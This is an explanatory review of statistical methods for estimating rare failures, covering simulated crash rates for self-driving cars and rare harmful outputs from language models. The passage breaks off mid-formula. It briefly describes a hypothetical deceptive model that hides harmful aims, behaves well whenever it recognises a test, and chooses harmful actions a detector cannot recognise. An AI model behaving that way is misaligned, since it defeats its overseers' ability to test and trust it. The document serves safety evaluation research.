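In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles on real roads, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The low end follows from the rule of three. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own death rate was no higher. Measuring a rate of that size to within 10% takes about 384 deaths, or 35 billion miles. GlobalSpec quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

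Ten years later, one fleet has nearly reached the low end. Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). They had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But a rate based on three crashes has a relative error of nearly 60%, and because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, these figures don't give a separate fatality rate.

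Data from road driving also come too late for many decisions. A developer wants to know the crash rate before releasing the software and again after every major change, but a fleet's driving record combines data from many software versions.

### From recorded traffic to a crash rate

Most simulation studies combine five parts:

1. A traffic model, fitted to recorded driving, gives the probability of each move that another driver might make in a given situation.
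2. A distribution over scenarios gives the probability of each starting situation, such as the speeds of the vehicles and the gaps between them.
3. A simulator moves all the vehicles forward in short steps, often a tenth of a second, and tells the driving software what is around it.
4. A measure of danger scores each run. A common one is the smallest time to collision, meaning the time until two vehicles would touch if they carried on as they were.
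5. A rare-event sampler, usually importance sampling, makes dangerous runs more common and reweights them.

A run's weight is the product of the weights of its time steps. If the sampler makes one driver's sharp cut-in a hundred times as likely and a second driver's mistake ten times as likely, a run that contains both has a weight of one thousandth.

Scenarios can be replayed, perturbed or generated. In a replay, the tested software takes the place of one driver in a recording while everyone else does what they did before. Waymo (2023) cites its own reconstructions of fatal crashes, along with collision-avoidance tests, as evidence that its cars reduce injuries. Reconstructions can show whether the software would have avoided a crash that people had, but not how often it would have crashes of its own. A pure replay also becomes unrealistic once the software behaves differently from the original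 driver, because the other road users can't react. For example, if the software brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may hit it.

To perturb a scenario, the tester varies a few of its numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of driving recordings and described each by two numbers, the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. They could then test combinations that are rare in the recordings. The car that cuts in keeps a constant speed throughout, so it doesn't react to the vehicle being tested.

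In a generated scenario, a model drives all the other vehicles step by step, so they can respond to the tested car throughout a trip. Some recent generators learn from crash records. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) scores its generator partly by the share of runs that end in a collision. The generator deliberately makes collisions common, so this share isn't a real-world crash rate.

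### Six vehicles on a Californian highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80, one of them controlled by the software being tested. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on the same road, and used the differences between the networks to represent the range of human driving styles. Each run drew a driving style along with starting positions, angles and speeds, about 500 random inputs in all. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, and they used the cross-entropy method to search for a proposal distribution that produced dangerous runs more often.

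For a system that relied mainly on lidar (a laser sensor), a baseline of 1.3 million plain runs put the probability of a dangerous run at 12.4 in a million at the strictest threshold, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs, the learned proposal gave 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20 in a million with a standard error of 14, based on only two dangerous runs. Across all the experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The gain is modest partly because weights become unstable with hundreds of inputs, so the researchers kept the proposal close to normal traffic.

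Some of the accelerated estimates look too low. At a looser threshold, the learned proposal gave an estimate of 1,080 in a million, while the 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330. Chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in 80. For a second system, which drove using camera images, the learned proposal gave a lower estimate than plain runs at all four thresholds. A proposal that misses part of the failure region would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs.

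The measure of danger also affected which crashes the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated time to collision from the centre of the tested car, so a sideswipe scored as more dangerous than a front or rear collision, and the dangerous runs included many sideswipes. A study concerned mainly with deaths would need a different measure.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

O'Kelly's sampler set all the random inputs at the start of a run. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead trained an adversary that could intervene at every step. In a small grid world where the failure probability was about 4 in 1,000, this method needed 552 episodes to estimate it, instead of about 19,300.

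Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), applied a similar idea to much rarer crashes. Their simulated drivers behave normally except at a few critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move. All other moves keep their natural probabilities, which cancel out of the weight, so the weights are much more stable than when the sampler changes hundreds of inputs at once.

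The network learns by trial and error, with a reward designed to reduce the variance of the final estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues deleted those moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

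The reweighted estimate from runs with the trained traffic agreed with the estimate from 234 million plain runs, each covering 400 metres of a simulated two-lane highway. The tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million plain runs, or about 0.6 times per million miles, and in about 3 of every 1,000 runs with the trained traffic. The table lists the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, which requires about 30 crashes under plain sampling.

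| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

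On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The track figures for plain testing were calculated rather than measured, because driving 25 million laps was not feasible. The counts also leave out the runs used to train the traffic, but a tester can use the same trained traffic for several systems. It sped up testing of a second driving model by a factor of about 1,000.

Mistakes in the training can be hard to notice. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own training data, the simulated crash rate rose, which suggested that the training was working, but the final estimates were too low. They could detect the mistake because they had the plain runs to compare with, and they fixed it by collecting the data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout.

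### A thousand times the human crash rate

The newest large experiment is by Liu and colleagues, including several members of Feng's team. They tested Autoware Universe, the latest version of a widely used open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The route has intersections, roundabouts and a main road.

Ordinary driving recordings contain very few crashes, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add driver errors to their traffic model. In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, they give each simulated driver a small probability of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjust the probabilities of different kinds of human error over several rounds until the simulated crashes match crash statistics.

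In about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan (3.00 per million miles). The test also revealed specific faults. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck after planning a new path around another vehicle, a fault the developers later fixed. At an intersection, it stopped on a green light for a car facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

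The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the baseline. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware Universe, about 2,000 times its human baseline of 1.86 crashes per million miles. The drop from 2,000 to 1,000 times the human rate comes more from a higher human baseline than from a lower crash rate for the software.

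The gap between this result and Feng's is much larger. The 21 million plain tests in the table imply that an earlier Autoware car crashed about 1.4 times per million tests at Mcity. Even allowing for short tests, its crash rate per mile was hundreds of times lower than in the new experiment. Both the software version and the traffic model changed between the two experiments, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

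Software this unsafe is also an easy case for the method. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, it would take about 33,000 simulated miles to get 100 crashes by plain sampling, compared with 33 million for software as safe as a Michigan driver. Feng's highway experiment is better evidence that importance sampling works at the low crash rates a commercial system would need.

### What the simulator leaves out

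Importance sampling recovers the crash rate in the simulated world. When Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, they mean that its expected result matches that of plain sampling in the same simulator. DNV, a company that certifies industrial systems, notes a similar limit in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Its upper bounds on failure probability hold only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

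A simulator without glare, for example, will leave out every crash that happens because low sun blinds the cameras, however long it runs.

Much of this work leaves out **perception**. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects, as did the TeraSim test, so neither estimate includes crashes in which the car fails to see something. O'Kelly and colleagues gave one of their systems rendered camera images, but those simulations ran about 15 times slower. Skipping perception will become harder as more developers use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated sensors, whose images would have to be realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real ones.

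Simulations model other drivers' reactions using recordings of people driving among people. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show how people interact with automated vehicles. If an automated car brakes more often or more suddenly than a person would, drivers behind it may hit it more often or learn to leave more room, and a model fitted to human traffic can't show which.

Liu's sampler identifies dangerous moves using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. Its proposal distribution therefore concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a person, and the sampler may rarely select those that are dangerous only for the software.

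**Situations missing from the simulation** are the hardest to deal with, since nobody knows how much they contribute to the crash rate. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of vehicles, but not the weather, roadworks or other temporary changes. Liu's test assumed daytime, dry weather and a 30 mph speed limit. Collecting more recordings helps only slowly because crashes are so rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any one moment between one in a billion and one in a million, and shows that even very large datasets give noisy estimates of it.

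Some harm also happens after the simulation stops. Each of Liu's laps ends when the tested car crashes. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged the person about 20 feet. A simulation that ends at first contact would record the collision but not the dragging.

### Do simulated crash rates match real ones?

Liu and colleagues adjusted the error probabilities of their simulated human drivers to fit crash statistics. They report 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Because it concerns crashes between human drivers, it gives no direct evidence about crashes that involve an automated car.

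In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted a more independent test. They say that few simulators fitted only to ordinary driving get crash rates right even to an order of magnitude, and they blame the usual assumption that drivers' deviations from expected behaviour follow a bell curve. They trained a network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and its standard deviation, then compared the predictions with the real accelerations. Deviations of more than five predicted standard deviations were about 70,000 times as common as a bell curve implies.

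Their alternative has a heavy tail. The probability of a deviation larger than σ predicted standard deviations is

(1 + σ/a)^(−1/|k|)

where a sets the scale and |k| the heaviness of the tail. With a = 5 and |k| = 0.21, typical values in their data, about 3.7% of accelerations are more than five predicted standard deviations away.

They then simulated traffic with each distribution, without any correction to fit crash records. Using German highway data, the bell-curve model produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although about 70 would be expected at the real human rate of about 2 crashes per million miles. The heavy-tailed model produced 3.1 per million. For automated vehicles, it produced 1.3 per million, compared with reported rates of 0.6 to 1.0.

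This is good evidence that the tail of the traffic model can determine whether a simulator produces any crashes. The agreement with real crash rates is much weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues report no statistically significant differences, but their test statistics imply that the heavy-tailed results come from only four or five simulated crashes for human drivers and about eight for automated ones. With four crashes, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 8 crashes per million miles.

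The bell curve may also have failed partly because it was too narrow, and a wider one might have produced some crashes too. For one group of automated cars, the fitted formula puts about 21% of accelerations more than five predicted standard deviations from the mean. No distribution can have more than 4% that far out if the standard deviations are correct, so the network's predicted standard deviations for those cars were too small.

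Both studies compare crashes of all kinds, and there seems to be no published comparison of simulated and observed rates for severe crashes. Such a comparison would need a model of how impacts injure people, because Feng, Liu and their colleagues measure severity by the difference in speed at impact, while road records count injuries. There are also too few severe crashes for a precise comparison. Even in Waymo's 271.3 million miles there were only about three, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Two simulators' estimates could differ tenfold within that range and both be consistent with the record.

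## How is the probability of a rare harmful output from a language model estimated?

Testers can run a language model directly and read its answers, so they don't need a simulated environment like the roads used to test self-driving cars. But some harmful answers are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, and someone has to judge which answers are harmful.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software can pick the highest-scoring token every time, so that the same query always gets the same answer, or draw each token at random according to these probabilities, so that the answer varies from one attempt to the next.

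### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A harmful output can be rare because the query that causes it is unusual, or because a common query rarely produces it. The per-query failure probability, Q(c), is the probability that a fixed query c yields the harmful output. The overall failure rate is the average of Q(c) over the queries that people actually send.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail in very different ways. Suppose that model A always fails on one query in a million and never on the others, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query. A tester can find B's failure by repeating any query enough times, but will find A's only if they happen to choose a query that triggers it.

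Most research deals with one source of rarity at a time, by fixing either the query or the way the model responds to it.

### Rare inputs in very small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two or four layers. They made the output deterministic by always taking the token with the highest logit. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used the event that the model's next token is a particular target token. They drew the inputs from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, with every token drawn independently.

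Because the models were so small, Wu and Hilton could run each one on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to establish the true probabilities. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

They compared two approaches:

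- **Importance sampling over inputs** makes tokens that raise the target's logit more common, then reweights. One version changes the probability of each token separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- **Extrapolation from activations** uses the numbers that the network computes between input and output. The main version records the last layer's activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic records, and counts how many would produce the target. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

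To score an estimate, they divided the true probability by it to get a ratio r, and calculated the loss r − ln(r) − 1. A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
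| Bell curve fitted to logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens changed separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage in the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But none of the methods was accurate. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to estimates that are always about 4 times too low, or always about 11 times too high.

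Even these losses make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. They also point out that a developer worried about a single token could block it, whereas real harm is likely to involve long answers or actions in the world.

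### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

Importance sampling over inputs fails if the search never finds a bad input. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is computationally infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate. It is one in 2^256 if the output is treated as random.

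The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that AI safety needs methods for estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs, because testers can't search all possible inputs and users may later search harder than the testers did. A deceptive model, meaning one that hides harmful aims during training, might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. Such a model would probably make a mistake occasionally, but perhaps too rarely for any tester to see. A harmless model would be far less likely to do something catastrophic by accident, so even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour could be enough to tell the two apart.

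Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and each depends on an internal feature that is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). That is too small to measure by sampling, so the estimate would have to come from the structure of the network.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the features activate independently. If a single cause activates all 20 together, the true probability is one in 100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10^38. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar counterexample to its own proposal, which is to model the activations one layer at a time. In the counterexample, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results match.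 They always match, but a method that doesn't retain how the first result was computed will treat the two as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of a match at 50%.

Wu and Hilton's data suggest that this is also a problem in practice. When they gave the recombination method many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. More samples can't correct a false assumption of independence. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling. The Center is right that search has a weakness, but a method that avoids searching still relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

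### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same small models and input distributions but apply splitting to the activations. Splitting needs small random changes, which are hard to make in text because changing even one token can have a large effect. Activations are continuous, so they can be changed by tiny amounts.

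The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target becomes the top-ranked token when the score reaches zero. The method starts with activations that resemble those recorded on real inputs. As it raises the score threshold, a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real activations keeps the copied activations from drifting towards values that the network would almost never produce.

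Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, without Wu and Hilton's adjustment. Without the adjustment, importance sampling over inputs did much worse, because it often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more across target tokens.

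The top-ranked method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu use a loss that makes this explicit through a parameter α. For each probability t between the true value and the estimate, they multiply t's distance from the true value by t^(−α), then integrate over t. They rescale the total so that a given relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity, and add a small constant to t so that an estimate of zero has a finite loss. Without that constant, α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and α = 1.5 gives the same loss to an estimate ten times too low as to one ten times too high.

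A method whose estimates are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half has an average loss of 2.96 at α = 1.5 and 4.05 at α = 2. A method whose estimates are always twenty times too high has a loss of 5.39 at α = 1.5 and 2.05 at α = 2. The first method therefore does better at α = 1.5, while the second does better at α = 2 because it never underestimates.

The same reversal happened in the experiment. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination beat splitting.

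Penalising underestimates more heavily makes sense when the event is a catastrophe, but the recombination method scores best under that penalty only because of a bias whose size the analyst wouldn't know in real use. Adding a stated safety margin to splitting's less biased estimate would be a more transparent way to be cautious, though the margin would have to be large because splitting's errors vary so much.

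Parulekar and Liu also list reasons to doubt the estimates. Some of the activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any possible text. On hexadecimal inputs, some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion event occurred only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Nobody has shown that the method works on models with more than four layers.

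### Ten thousand answers to one query

Research on rare outputs uses larger models and real harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and added no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. For each query, they first generated one greedy answer by always choosing the most likely token. They then drew 10,000 random answers and had an automated grader score them all.

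| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer per attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that most of its answers are harmful. A test with one answer per query can make a model look much safer than it is for people who ask repeatedly, or for an operator with millions of users.

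Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a variant of the model that is more prone to harmful outputs. The tester can calculate the exact probability of any answer under both models, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. For example, if 300 of 1,000 answers from the variant are harmful and their average weight is 1/3,000, the estimate is 300 × (1/3,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

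The variant has to stay close to the original because the weights of an answer's tokens multiply, like those of the time steps in a traffic simulation. If each token in a 200-token answer is 2% more likely under one model than the other, the whole answer is about 50 times as likely.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested the method on two milder problems, flattering the user and inventing facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

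The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. The researchers compared their estimates with plain estimates from 10,000 samples, which contain one failure on average if the probability is one in 10,000. They also left out queries for which plain sampling found no failures. Some of their estimates are far lower than one in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked these independently.

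In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer importance-sampling method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. Among the most easily verified events, estimating the probability of those rarer than one in 10 million took on average over 800 times less computation than with plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, the error at the 95th percentile of repeated runs still averaged a factor of about 16. An estimate with that much error is useful for distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from three in a million.

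Small changes to a query can change the estimate more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make the queries more effective. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one query therefore applies to that exact wording, and may be a poor guide to other ways of asking the same thing.

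### Moving effort to promising answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building a variant. All the text comes from the original model, but the algorithm spends more of its effort on partial answers that seem likely to become harmful:

1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
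3. Sort the partial answers into bins, so that answers with similar prospects of becoming harmful are together.
4. Give each occupied bin a number of places, n, usually about the same for every bin. Fill the places by drawing from the bin's answers at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The same answer can be drawn more than once.
5. If the answers in the bin had a total weight of W, give each of the n copies a weight of W/n.
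6. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 look harmless while 2 look risky. Each group forms a bin, which is resampled to 50 copies. Each harmless-looking copy now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each risky copy has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the risky copies and none of the others turn out harmful, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. If the true probability were 0.2%, 100 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 82% of the time.

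The estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm chooses the bins. An answer with weight w, in a bin with total weight W, gets n × w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the copies' expected total weight is w, the answer's original weight. Copying therefore redistributes computation without changing the expected result, and the model's own probabilities determine what happens between copying steps.

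Bad bins still make the estimate erratic. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, estimating how often one opening leads to a toxic story. Plain sampling of about a million stories gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran the algorithm with a budget of 14,336 samples per run. The last column compares the algorithm's efficiency with that of plain sampling.

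| How the algorithm chose the bins | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By the grader's score of the text so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By activations at first, then by the grader's score (best setting) | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The grader's score is a poor predictor early in a story, because the first few words rarely show whether the story will become toxic. The model's activations seem to contain some of that information sooner.

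Even the best setting only about halved the number of samples needed. The standard deviation of its estimates was larger than their average, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Its main practical advantage was that it rarely gave an estimate of zero, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would do so about 84% of the time. Angell's method had a standard deviation of 3.72 on this task, for an efficiency of about 0.6, which is below that of plain sampling. But a few dozen runs are too few to compare such variable estimates precisely.

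Liu and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the probabilities of three kinds of harmful answer, whose reference values were 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%. The version that used activations came closer to the reference than Angell's method in all three cases. But the two more likely kinds aren't rare, and plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples should have given about as small a spread in the estimates for both. At 0.25%, the spread was less than half of what plain sampling would give, but this is from only five runs.

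The weighted-ensemble method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the weighted-ensemble estimates were between 28.5 and 33 in 100,000. Angell's method and a similar one gave about 12 in 100,000, because their proposals had concentrated on outputs that met the original, narrower definition.

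### Who can use these methods?

Most of these methods need a model's internals, meaning its parameters or activations, which the developers of many commercial models keep private.

| Method | Source of rarity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Inputs or outputs | Ability to send queries |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Inputs | Internals, and the exact probability of each input |
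| Recombining activations, or splitting on them | Inputs | Internals |
| Importance sampling with a variant of the model | Outputs | Internals |
| Weighted ensemble, bins based on activations | Outputs | Internals |
| Weighted ensemble, bins based on the grader's score | Outputs | Ability to continue partial answers |

An outside tester without access to the model's internals can therefore use only plain sampling or the last method in the table, which was less efficient than plain sampling on the story task. Developers can use every method on their own models, so the best estimates of rare failures will probably come from the companies that sell the systems.

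### When the grader is wrong

A program can check exactly whether a model produced a particular token, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Nobody can read millions of answers, so researchers usually have another AI model judge them.

Let p be the true share of harmful answers, r the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

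m = rp + f(1 − p)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this formula at Pinterest, where an AI model labels samples of the content that users see. The paper notes that false alarms matter far more than misses when violations are rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of what it flags is harmless.

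For rarer failures, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Out of 10 million answers, it will flag 100 that are harmful and about 10,000 that are not. The measured rate is about 101 in 100,000, roughly 100 times the true rate. A larger sample or a better sampling method can reduce the random error in this estimate, but it won't remove the bias caused by the grader's mistakes.

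*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the measured rate is too low when failures are common, because missed harmful answers then outnumber false alarms. For a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the two errors cancel out at a true rate of about 1%, and below that the measured rate is too high.

If the tester knows r and f, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

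p = (m − f) / (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues apply this correction when f is more than about a tenth of the measured rate. The correction is nearly useless for very rare failures because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. In the example, the tester would have to know f to within about one in a million to estimate p to within 10%, which would take about a billion reliably labeled harmless answers.

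Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work than having them check every answer. In the example, they would read about 10,100 answers instead of 10 million and find the 100 that are harmful. This removes the false alarms, but harmful answers that were not flagged are still missed.

If a grader misses harmful outputs, the measured rate can be meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI grader that monitored automated agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. On one set of conversations, the grader reported no failures although there were some. No formula can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero, so the operator needs people to label a sample independently.

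Importance sampling is also vulnerable to grader errors. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request nearly every time, while the variant used for sampling refuses half the time. A refusal from the variant then has an average weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, that mistake adds about 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is about 200 times a true rate of one in 100,000. But such a sample contains only a few hundred flagged answers, so a person can check them all.

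Grader errors could also inflate the share of queries with at least one harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per query, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one flag for 63% of queries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The grader used by Angell and colleagues seems to have had a lower rate, since it flagged at least one Olmo-3-7B answer for only 17.9% of queries. If false alarms were equally likely on every answer, their rate could be no higher than about 2 in 100,000. But the rate could be higher on other models' answers, and even 2 in 100,000 is far above the smallest probabilities in the study.

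The same problem affects the Alignment Research Center's proposal to tell deceptive models from harmless ones. If harmless models set off the catastrophe detector by mistake more often than deceptive models reveal themselves, the estimates can't separate the two. A capable deceptive model might also choose harmful actions that the detector can't recognise, so its estimated probability of catastrophe would look the same as a harmless model's.

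## Can tests before release forecast failures at the scale of real use?

A developer might test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send many millions a day. Estimating the failure probability of each tested query doesn't show how the model will handle the rest. Researchers have tried two ways to forecast failures at that scale. One is to measure how close the test queries come to causing a failure, then extrapolate to a much larger number of queries with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The other is to replay real conversations with the new model before its release and count the failures.

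### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

A test with one answer per query records only passes and failures. If one query has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and another has 1 in a billion, both will almost certainly pass, although one is a million times riskier than the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these per-query failure probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

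1. Measure the failure probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in real use. Read off the score and convert it back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

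The score goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so the result converts back to a valid probability however far the tester extends the line.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

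S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), with ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β)

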